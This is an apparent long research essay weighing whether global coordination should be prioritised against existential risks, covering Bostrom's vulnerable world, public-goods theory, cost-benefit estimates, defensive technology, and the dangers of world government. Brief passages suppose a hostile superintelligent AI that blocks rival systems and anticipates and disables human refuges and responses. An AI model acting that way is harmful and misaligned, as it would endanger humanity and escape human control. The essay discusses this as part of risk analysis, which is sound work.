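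Type 2a is the closest to actual history. By the mid-1960s each superpower could strike back after a nuclear attack, partly because its enemy could not find its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side fired first might have escaped retaliation, and fear of being attacked first could have been enough to start a war.

### Two missing capacities

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and he thinks two of them have limited promise. Stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, since it would mean permanent stagnation. Changing people's motives would do little about Type 1 dangers. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce those dangers by only 5% or 10%. Halving their number helps only if the people who remain are too few to do the damage, and nobody knows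 how many it would take.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom's example of such policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious activity for officers to review. He calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. For governance, he has in mind an institution that could order states to dismantle a weapon, inspect them as intrusively as necessary, and force reluctant states to police their own people. He notes that a single superpower would also suffice if it were dominant enough to impose safety measures in an emergency. His argument therefore supports effective control, which may not require agreement among states.

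If better policing arrives before better global governance, it might make Type 2a dangers worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

Bostrom's argument about timing comes closest to showing that coordination should be the first priority. He argues against waiting to cooperate until a black ball comes into view. He notes that both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States need time to explain why an arrangement is necessary, negotiate it and set it up, and one holdout can delay everyone for years, while a disaster might come with only days or hours of warning.

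This is a good reason not to count on improvised cooperation, but Bostrom thinks the hypothesis gives only a reason for stronger policing and governance, and that other considerations might outweigh it. He takes the strength of this reason to be roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He says it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials in biology laboratories and strengthening the treaty against biological weapons, but adds that these cover only some dangers and may not last.

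### Weakest links and best shots

How much coordination is needed to protect against a global danger depends on whose effort determines everyone's safety. This protection is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what others receive. Economists distinguish several kinds of public good.

The largest single contribution to a best-shot good determines how much of it everyone gets. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful mission would save everybody, and a single country would have good reason to pay for it alone. A review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* adds that leaders would still prefer another country to pay, so states can undersupply even these goods if they don't coordinate.

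The smallest contribution determines how much of a weakest-link good everyone gets. Smallpox could return from any country that still had it, so no country could safely stop vaccinating until every country had eliminated it. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors paid $98 million towards eradication and endemic countries paid $200 million. The United States, the largest donor, now saves the equivalent of its contribution every 26 days on vaccination and health care. Rich countries can therefore benefit from helping poor ones when safety depends on the weakest contributor.

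The Effective Altruism Forum post that argues for cooperation on engineered pandemics and AI treats both as weakest-link cases. A virus released in any country could spread everywhere. If the first superintelligent AI system had harmful aims, it might prevent anyone from building a better one, so the least careful developer could decide the outcome for everybody. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues for treaties on the grounds that harm from AI crosses borders and competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

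These classifications depend on how the technology turns out. The post's counterexample is a device that could make a vaccine against any virus within seconds, which would turn pandemic defence into a best-shot good. AI safety would be one too if a careful developer were sure to finish first and could then stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports a statement by scientists calling for governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good, but that label applies whether or not AI safety is a best-shot good.

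Smallpox is also a misleading model, because no country gained anything by keeping the disease. The term "weakest-link good" describes how much harm one laggard can do, but not whether it has a reason to lag. A government might hope to gain a lasting advantage by building powerful AI before its rivals. The forum post acknowledges this and predicts that cooperation will be easier on engineered pandemics, which would probably be bad for everyone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that coordination on AI is harder than past arms control over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though it argues only informally for some of the conditions it relies on. Coordination is most valuable and hardest to achieve when one careless party can ruin things for everyone and expects to benefit from its carelessness.

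### An attempt to score the cause

The forum post scores cooperation on these two dangers using 80,000 Hours' system, at 14 for importance, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability. The scales are logarithmic, so two extra points mean a tenfold increase.

The post bases its importance score on Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are about 10% from AI and 3.3% from engineered pandemics. It assumes that better cooperation would prevent at least one in twenty of these catastrophes. A twentieth of the combined 13.3% is about 0.7 percentage points, within the post's range of 0.5% to 1%. The one-in-twenty figure is based on the author's intuition, supported by a guess that earlier arms control could have prevented about a tenth of the Cold War's near misses.

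The post scores neglectedness by adding up the budgets of eight organisations, which come to $57 million a year, and doubling the total to allow for related work elsewhere. Most of the figures with dates are from 2017 to 2020, so the score is out of date. The post also cautions that money is a poor measure of neglectedness because attention from governments matters more. The tractability score is based on a general impression that states have a moderate record when benefits are uncertain, not on an estimate of what additional work would achieve.

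The post's author reports no formal training in economics, philosophy or international relations, and is only about 60% confident that better cooperation alone could prevent a significant share of these catastrophes. One main doubt is that governments may be unable to monitor small groups closely enough, or may manage it only by seriously invading people's privacy. The scores are best read as a sketch of what someone would have to believe to rank cooperation among the top priorities.

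80,000 Hours itself is less enthusiastic. It describes fixing global coordination as "extremely difficult but high impact if it succeeds" in *Improving incentives and governance for global public goods*. It thinks the broader problem could be among the best to work on, but knows of fewer high-impact openings there than on its top priorities.

### Competition that nobody chose

Coordination might matter even if humanity were in no danger of extinction. Assadi argues that an evolutionary future, shaped by competition rather than choice, is hard to avoid without a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. A world government, or separate powers acting together, could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but do harm in the long run. A strong defensive advantage would make such a ban unnecessary. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, for example,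 kept their way of life because farmers had no ships to reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.21, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. Assadi adds that anyone who thinks humanity may die out or lose control to AI first should scale the result down. If the chance of that is 20%, the 21% falls to about 17%.

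It is only a lower bound because the conditions make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future but don't guarantee it. A world government could choose badly or collapse. Assadi points out that even one that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

Assadi concludes that dismissing the possibility takes very confident beliefs about the future. It takes a little less confidence than that suggests, because if each of the three probabilities were 20%, their product would be only 0.8%. But each probability after the first applies to a world where something has already gone wrong. A world that has failed to form a government may also be bad at other kinds of coordination, which would make the later probabilities higher. However, a world government might have failed to form because defence was so strong that nobody could conquer anyone,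 which would make the last probability lower.

The formula gives a reason to work on coordination, but not to put it first. If the lower bound were the true probability, cutting the 0.6 for multilateral coordination to 0.5 would lower the result from 21% to 17.5%. Cutting the 0.5 for defensive advantage to 0.4 would lower it to 16.8%, so a ten-point reduction through defensive technology would have a slightly larger effect. Assadi also leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be, and suspects that preventing one may be intractable.

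He is more hopeful that technology could improve the odds of coordination. He draws on the political scientist James Fearon to give two reasons why rational states fail to make bargains that would benefit them all. They may have different information about their relative strength, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. They could divide it 60 to 40 and avoid the war. But the weaker country has to worry that the stronger one will gain more strength from its share and soon try to take the rest.

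One proposed remedy is for each state to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the treaty. Another is for rivals to build machines together that enforce their agreements automatically. A 2015 programming contest showed how such machines could be rigged, by asking contestants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a country take credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

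*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two ways explosive growth might produce a world government. A single country or coalition could become more powerful than everyone else combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global institutions to manage the change and avoid a race. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government, partly because of the danger of tyranny.

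### Whether unity would lower the risk

All these arguments assume that effective coordination would make the world safer, which is not obvious in the case of a world government. Putting every country under one government would end wars between countries by definition, but the disputes behind them could continue as civil wars, revolts and factional struggles. States already suffer from all of these, and a world state would govern a more varied population than any existing state.

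Nuclear weapons make such struggles more dangerous. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup's leaders at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. He also suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from secretly building another. Any faction that tried to take over the institution would want to control that arsenal.

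The best reply is that conflict within a state is usually milder than conflict between states. Political parties rarely build rival arsenals, and revolutions are uncommon in well-designed states. If a world government were as stable as the most stable democracies today, replacing international rivalry with party politics would probably be a large gain. But those democracies govern far smaller populations, and nobody knows whether a world government could be as stable.

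A single authority could also be incompetent. Governments regularly mishandle foreseeable disasters, such as earthquakes along known faults. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear test, Castle Bravo, would yield about 6 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, and the test yielded 15. Rivalry did not cause this mistake, and a world government's scientists could have made it too. Bostrom's Type 0 dangers would therefore remain even in a well-coordinated world.

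Unity could still give people more time to look for mistakes. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines a case in which the calculations left a 1% chance that would have taken ten more years to rule out. American leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. A united world would have had much less reason to hurry.

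Experience with shared resources offers a little evidence that a single authority helps. Many countries manage their own forests well, while fishing fleets badly overfish waters that several countries share. But forests are also easier to manage, because a government can make one company responsible for one plot of trees, whereas fish move around. Comparing fisheries inside one country's waters with those that several countries share would be a fairer test. The fishers of Alanya also managed their waters without a state to enforce the rules.

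These doubts matter because the case for putting coordination first depends on how much risk would remain once the world coordinated. If civil conflict and error kept that risk at 1% a century, raising the chance of coordination by one percentage point in the worked example would be worth about 0.6v instead of 64v.

Bostrom argues for institutions that can prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies. These institutions could leave most other matters to states, so factions would have less to gain by capturing them than by capturing a government that ran everything. But they would still have to be strong enough to disarm a great power against its will, so their mistakes and internal quarrels could endanger everyone.

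## The view that poor prospects change the methods but not the priority

Holders of the third view accept that the main powers may never restrain one another. They conclude that effort should shift from diplomacy to work that one state, company or donor can do alone, without shrinking in total. For example, a government that expects no treaty on engineered viruses can still stock masks, filter the air in its hospitals and keep vaccine factories ready. The view is right only if such work can remove much of the risk and is worth doing even if the future turns out to be short or badly governed.

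### What a government would buy for its own citizens

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it cares only about its own living citizens. They use the United States as their example, and count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people.

They start from Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, 10% from AI and about 3% from engineered pandemics, and add his 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85% within a decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

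They weigh this against a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a network that monitors rivers and wastewater for spreading pathogens, research on AI safety and several steps to reduce nuclear danger. They assume the package would cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points and think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

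To compare lives with dollars, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its low figure and $11.8 million as its main one. A cut of 0.1 points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley then discount the benefit, because it arrives later than the cost:

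| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $646 billion | about $8 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.60 | $20 |

About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people alive in 2025. Counting only those people lowers the cautious estimate of the benefit to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

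This sum does not depend on what happens after the people it counts have died, so it includes no estimate of how long humanity will last, how dangerous later centuries will be or whether states will ever coordinate. The figures would be the same if humanity were certain to die out in 2200. In the time of perils model, by contrast, lowering the chance of coordination from 50% to zero made the same effort about 800 times less valuable.

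The calculation doesn't depend on extinction being likely either. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone, but concludes that the likelihood and scale of such disasters strongly justify preventing them.

The least certain figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Their itemised costs allow a rough check, since more than 90% of the money goes to biological threats. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics contribute about 0.3 percentage points of risk per decade, so the biological measures would have to remove a third of that risk to reach 0.1 points on their own. That is a large share, though Ord's figure covers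 only existential catastrophes, and the risk of an engineered pandemic killing five billion people must be higher.

They also have an argument about pandemics that avoids such guesses. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened roughly once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

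Economists have reached similar conclusions about AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the problem, even with no weight on future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the planner would give up even more, at least 10% of consumption every year, to eliminate a risk of only about 1%. But nobody knows how to eliminate the risk completely, and a high willingness to pay is useful only if there are effective measures to fund.

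Passing a cost-benefit test is also not enough to support the third view, because many projects that aren't top priorities, such as road improvements, pass one. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. With a cut of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000. Either cost is well worth paying for a government that values a life at $7 million. But a donor who could save a life for several thousand dollars by buying malaria nets might reasonably prefer the nets. To put catastrophe prevention first, that donor would have to find measures much cheaper than the average in the package, or give weight to people not yet born. So the argument shows that governments should do this work whatever the prospects for coordination, but not that it should come before every other cause.

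### What remains for longtermists

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, might want governments to spend far more than this. Shulman and Thornley advise them not to ask for it, because a policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important would justify cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and no democratic government could sustain it. They also think it would achieve little more, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and additional ones tend to overlap.

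They illustrate the overlap with an engineered pathogen. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that one infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Persuading the world's biomedical researchers to work more safely might halve the first chance, and a monitoring network might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once the researchers are more careful, the network would reduce it by only 0.25.

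The example supports the third view when read in the other direction. Changing how researchers work worldwide takes many governments, while one government could pay for a good deal of monitoring. If governments fail to change research practices together, a single government gets twice as much benefit from its monitoring network.

The main exception to the overlap is what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive today. Their chief example is a refuge, a well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. A refuge would save too few people to count for much in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists make their case to the public, and that governments then spend what citizens are willing to give. Five dollars from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which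 they think would build extensive refuges.

One country could build a refuge without consulting anyone, but whether it should still depends partly on the prospects for coordination. Nearly all the value of a refuge lies in the civilization its occupants would found, which would be worth far more if the danger eventually passed.

### One pandemic and three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts, response keeps it from reaching a global scale, and resilience lets humanity survive and recover if it does. Extinction requires a failure of all three:

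chance of extinction = chance that a catastrophe starts × chance that it then becomes global × chance that it then causes extinction

Halving any of these chances halves the result, so they advise asking which one is easiest to halve. With a large budget, it is usually best to spend on every layer, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Agreement between states matters most for prevention, since the group can work in whichever country guards its laboratories least. A single state can secure its own laboratories and watch its own extremists, but an attack could still begin in another country.

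Response depends partly on other countries. Acting early in an epidemic does much more good than acting late, because epidemics grow exponentially. A country can test its own wastewater and keep masks and vaccine factories ready, but if the outbreak starts abroad, it depends on a foreign government to notice and report it. Resilience needs the least international agreement, because a state can store food, prepare to close its borders and build refuges by itself.

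Suppose, only to show how the layers combine, that the three chances are 10%, 20% and 5%. The risk of extinction is then 0.1%. If there is no agreement, the first chance stays at 10%. But if countries acting alone halve the second chance twice, to 5%, and the third once, to 2.5%, the risk falls to 0.0125%, an eighth of what it was. A treaty that halved the first chance would halve the risk again. That would be worth having, but most of the reduction would come without it. The formula does not show how hard each halving would be.

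Resilience may not be so easy to add. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new shelters would make little difference, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some of the same protection. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, the loss of electricity, pandemics and other disasters, and found no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia came out best, but even Australia would need continued trade and international cooperation. Isolation did help during Covid-19, when the more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths. The review relies on how often the literature mentions each country's advantages, so it presents the countries as illustrations and not as a ranking.

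Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also name bad global governance as a weakness that can damage many defences at once, and they leave open whether working on particular risks is better than working on weaknesses like this. That is a concession to people who put coordination first. In a footnote they add that closer global coordination can make countries more dependent on one another, which can help a failure in one country spread to others.

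### Developing defences first

Governments and donors can also influence which technologies arrive first. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose a policy much like Bostrom's, under almost the same name, and count safer substitutes among the technologies to speed up. Slowing dangerous technologies usually requires rivals to agree, since a country that holds back alone may just fall behind, but a country can speed up protective ones without that agreement. The paper's precedent is low-emission energy. Once one country has made solar panels cheap, others have a reason to buy them whether or not they have signed a climate treaty. An earlier version of the paper adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. However, someone must predict which inventions will reduce risk, which the paper finds is only sometimes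 possible.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a political reason for the same policy. He wants technology that keeps people safe without depending on the right people being in charge. He thinks free and decentralized societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard, the likely result is conflict and then rule by the strongest. He adds that central authorities can themselves be dangerous, and one of his examples is the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air.

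Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid-19. Filters already clean most indoor air, and pocket testers beep when they detect the virus. About 60% of people respond to the beep by putting on a mask, and stay home if they test positive. This brings the average number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies out within two months. The story is invented, but the mechanism is sound, and it works the same way regardless of who released the virus or where.

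Some of this work is under way. *The four pillars*, a forum post on biodefence, proposes protective equipment, buildings that block or kill germs, early detection of any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a "Wildfire" pandemic in which justified fear of a lethal virus causes essential services to break down. Reliable masks could help prevent this by keeping people at work in power stations and food depots until a vaccine was ready.

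The four-pillars plan comes from the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a private funder, and a donor can pursue it without a treaty. The host of an 80,000 Hours interview said that the programme had already paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the team thought its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half, though this is the team's own estimate. RAND (2025) examined whether the United States could protect itself against similarly extreme outbreaks, including a fast-spreading lethal one and one that is hard to detect.

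### Paying for benefits that go to others

A country's small share of the benefit need not stop it from acting. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the package is worth buying for the United States even though Americans make up less than 4% of the people saved. A smaller country would benefit less. If the package cost the same for every country, one with American incomes would need about 200 million people to justify buying it on their cautious assumptions, but only about 16 million on the assumptions they find more reasonable.

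Some measures are too expensive for any one country to fund alone. Shulman and Thornley describe a $1 trillion project that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would fail their cautious test for the United States but would pass for a group of countries that shared the cost. They put replacing fossil fuels in the same category.

Even when a measure is affordable, each country may be tempted to wait for another to pay. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, studied this problem for vaccine factories. They estimate that a global programme costing $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, which could vaccinate 70% of the world within six months of a new pandemic, would be worth about $500 billion more than waiting until a pandemic arrives. A programme for the United States alone would yield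 $61 billion, and one for Brazil alone $15 billion. These estimates exclude pandemics deadlier than the 1918 flu.

A country that builds factories early competes less for scarce supplies later, which helps other countries and gives them a reason to hold off building their own. But if no country has built any, the coming shortage will be severe, and the reason to go first is strongest. Glennerster and colleagues conclude that a situation in which no country invests can't be stable.

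In practice, they report, owners were shutting down or converting vaccine capacity left over from Covid-19. This is a problem for the third view, because governments were passing up a large gain that required no foreign government's consent, so a failed treaty wasn't the cause. Shulman and Thornley point out that anyone who campaigns for safety bears much of the burden and gets little of the benefit, and that politicians have few incentives to take up the cause. Someone pessimistic about diplomacy should therefore be somewhat pessimistic about national policy too. Acting alone still has an advantage, because campaigners can win in one country at a time, and each win helps even if the next country refuses.

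### Dangers that anyone can set off

Worldwide policing may not be necessary even if any small group can start a catastrophe. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with a deadly engineered virus without mass surveillance. This is a good reply for pandemics, because surviving an attack is much less of a weakest-link problem for countries than preventing one.

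The reply is much weaker for AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that an adversary trying to leave no survivors can anticipate people's plans to survive. A hostile AI system might therefore find the refuges or disable the response, so nearly all the protection would have to come from never building one. One state can pay for safety research and give the results away, but it can't make a reckless foreign developer use them. Shulman and Thornley themselves note that the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. AI also accounts for more than half the risk in their calculation.

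Buterin takes this objection seriously. If superintelligent AI may be only a few years away, speeding up good technology is not enough, and someone must also slow down dangerous technology. He prefers to do this through legal liability for people who use, supply or build AI systems. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. One design would make industrial AI chips stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorization every week. No state could run such a system alone, so Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralized defence, ends up proposing global coordination against the danger Ord rates highest.

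### Rivals and the pressure to agree

Some defences frighten other countries. A missile shield that could stop a retaliatory strike would give a nuclear rival a reason to strike before the shield was finished. Shulman and Thornley mention that most nuclear risk may come from future technologies that cast doubt on a country's ability to retaliate. Air filters pose no such threat, but a secret vaccine might, because a state that had protected its own people could release the virus on others. The obvious remedy is to share the vaccine. Buterin's imagined vaccine has open instructions that any modern medical facility can follow, and Glennerster and colleagues suggest that countries use their spare factories to supply others when their own outbreak is mild.

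Acting alone could also make agreements harder to reach. Glennerster and colleagues argue that a country is more likely to join a joint vaccine programme if it believes the programme would collapse without it. A country with its own factories has less to fear from a collapse, so it can hold out for better terms or stay away. But good defences also reduce the damage a cheat could do, so a treaty could work with less intrusive inspections and survive a few violations. Which effect is larger probably depends on how complete the protection is. A state that felt perfectly safe might stop negotiating, but no defence described here comes close to making a state that safe. A country with three months' supply of masks, for example, would still want inspectors in its neighbours' laboratories.

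## The view that a world government could be the greater danger

People who hold the fourth view can accept that a world government would end arms races and still hope that nobody creates one. They worry that a government with no rivals could become a tyranny, or adopt values that are less extreme but still bad, and then last indefinitely. If they are right, good prospects for unification are a reason for concern. The world might unite in a panic, after a war, or under whichever country gained a decisive lead in technology, and then be stuck with whatever government it had at that moment.

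### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the best-known version of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A totalitarian state is a dictatorship that tries to control every part of its people's lives, usually in the name of an official ideology. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan starts by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years before it lost the Second World War.

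Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky that past ones were. He argues that a regime can outlast its founder only if later leaders still believe in it, and they tend to lose faith when they see how people live in freer countries. The regime could cut them off from foreign influence, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma".

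A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. It would have no rivals to fall behind or be invaded by, and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with. Caplan therefore concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that makes succession easier.

His example of such a technology is genetics. In a passage from the chapter that he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he imagines a regime that uses genetic tests to keep independent thinkers out of the ruling party, or eventually breeds loyal citizens. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a more direct route, in which a dictator instructs an advanced AI system to keep enforcing the same policies after the dictator dies.

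North Korea fits the theory quite well, even though the Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and has twice passed power from father to son. The regime has kept most of its people away from foreign influence, and the country has fallen far behind as a result. Assadi puts its economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, and attributes its political influence to its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul. A world state could isolate its people in the same way without needing to deter anyone.

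Other cases suggest that tyrannies can soften from within. The forum essay *Singleton* mentions the Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao and France after the fall of Robespierre. It offers the informal impression that dictatorships are not very stable, that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and that they are unlikely to get much worse after the first few generations of leaders. If that is right, a world state that began peacefully and stayed decent for a century would be fairly safe.

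The same essay gives a reason to doubt this. Outside pressure may have helped cause reforms that look internal. Britain might not have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France, and the governments of Eastern Europe might have survived if fewer of their people had left. Isolated societies such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns offer a partial test, but no large, modern democracy has ever existed without other societies outside it.

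### How likely Caplan thinks it is

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He also gave estimates for particular conditions, which 80,000 Hours quotes:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
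| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening exists, but governments regulate it extensively | 10% |

Much of the gap between 0.1% and 25% follows almost by definition, so it is a weaker argument against unification than it looks. A world government could hardly exist if there were still as many independent countries as there are now. The 25% also covers cases where a totalitarian power conquers all other countries, as well as peaceful union. The probability might be much lower for a federation that democracies joined voluntarily.

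Even a 25% risk of tyranny could be worth accepting if the alternative were bad enough. Suppose a world state formed now and removed every other existential risk for a thousand years, but had a 25% chance of becoming a tyranny as bad as extinction. It would be worth having only if the risks it removed added up to more than 25% over that time, or about 2.8% per century. It would therefore be worth having if those risks were 20% per century, which would give humanity an 89% chance of perishing within the thousand years, but not if they were 1% per century, which would give a chance of less than 10%.

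The fourth view is therefore most plausible to people who, like Caplan, think the other risks are fairly low. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause. He isn't very worried about totalitarianism either, and says that readers who now fear for their own future are taking his chapter too seriously, but he thinks the scenario matters on the scale of world history.

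Caplan also draws on history to argue that people underrate doing nothing. Many countries that made no special effort against poverty in the twentieth century grew rich, he says, while many that waged "total war" on it starved. He fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could similarly lead people to accept a world government that turns out worse than the dangers it was meant to prevent. The comparison with poverty is weak, though, because a country that chose a bad economic policy could later copy a better one, while nobody can correct a policy that has led to extinction.

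80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% chance of permanent rule over about the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes such rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody then attempts it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is closer to Caplan's estimate than it looks, because his 5% covers a thousand years, which is about 0.5% per century.

Both are far below Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk over the next century, and 80,000 Hours ranks the problem somewhat below its top priorities. But it puts the chance of success at only 5% partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and a world that had already united would have no other states that could.

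### The checks that disappear

A world government could go wrong without being totalitarian. Bostrom, who thinks a singleton could be good or bad, lists several ways in which a world of many states limits the damage one state can do, none of which would help people living under a bad singleton. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, inventions from abroad may eventually reach it, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution.

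The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues mainly that people under a world government could not "vote with their feet" by emigrating, so they would lose a defence against bad government that works even where elections don't. It also argues that voters would know even less about a world government's policies than about their own country's. This is plausible, since each vote would count for less and there would be more policies to follow.

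Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries that a world government could decay with age. *Will World Government Rot?* says that some kinds of system keep improving while others get worse as they get older. Programmers add features to large software systems until the parts depend on one another so much that any change is difficult, and they usually have to start again eventually. Legal codes grow more tangled in a similar way. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a reference to a 2023 study by Scheffer and colleagues on the vulnerability of ageing states in premodern times.

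Open industries and whole ecosystems, by contrast, keep innovating for a long time, even though the firms and organisms in them decay, because new ones replace them. Innovation slows when very few firms dominate an industry. Hanson leaves open which kind of system global governance resembles. If it resembles a single firm, it would have no competitor to replace it when it declined.

The analogies make this a reasonable worry, but they don't show how fast a world government would decay. A firm that loses its customers closes within years, while a legal code can be tangled for centuries and still work tolerably. Hanson also notes that officials and experts in different countries already copy one another's policies in areas like medicine, finance and nuclear power, so some of the decay he fears could happen without a world government.

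The predictions of decay and permanent tyranny also partly conflict, because a world state that decays may fall apart, which would be dangerous but would end its rule. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, and that he fears a more capable kind. His example is futarchy, a system he has proposed in which people choose goals and betting markets identify the policies most likely to achieve them. If a world futarchy had the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents content, it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging, while humanity slowly dwindled towards extinction.

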